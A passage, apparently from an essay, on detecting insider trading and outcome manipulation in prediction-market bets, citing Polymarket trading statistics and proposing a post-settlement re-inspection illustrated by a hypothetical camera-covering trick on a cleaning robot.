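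Macey and Enriques describe a similar difficulty with bets on Polymarket. Mitts and Ofir flagged about 210,000 cases in which an account's trading in a particular market looked unusual. Of the cases that had been decided, 75.0% were on the winning side, barely more than the 74.4% implied by their prices. The most suspicious cases did much better and earned $171.8 million more than the prices implied. But we can't tell from trading records whether such profits came from skill, luck, secret information or control.

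The Bitcoin bets suggest another check: measuring the result again after the bet has settled. If A covers the robot's camera with a picture of a clean carpet and removes the picture after winning, a second inspection will find the stain. This works only if the effect of the steering is temporary, so it won't catch A botching a tap, which will still be leaking the next day.
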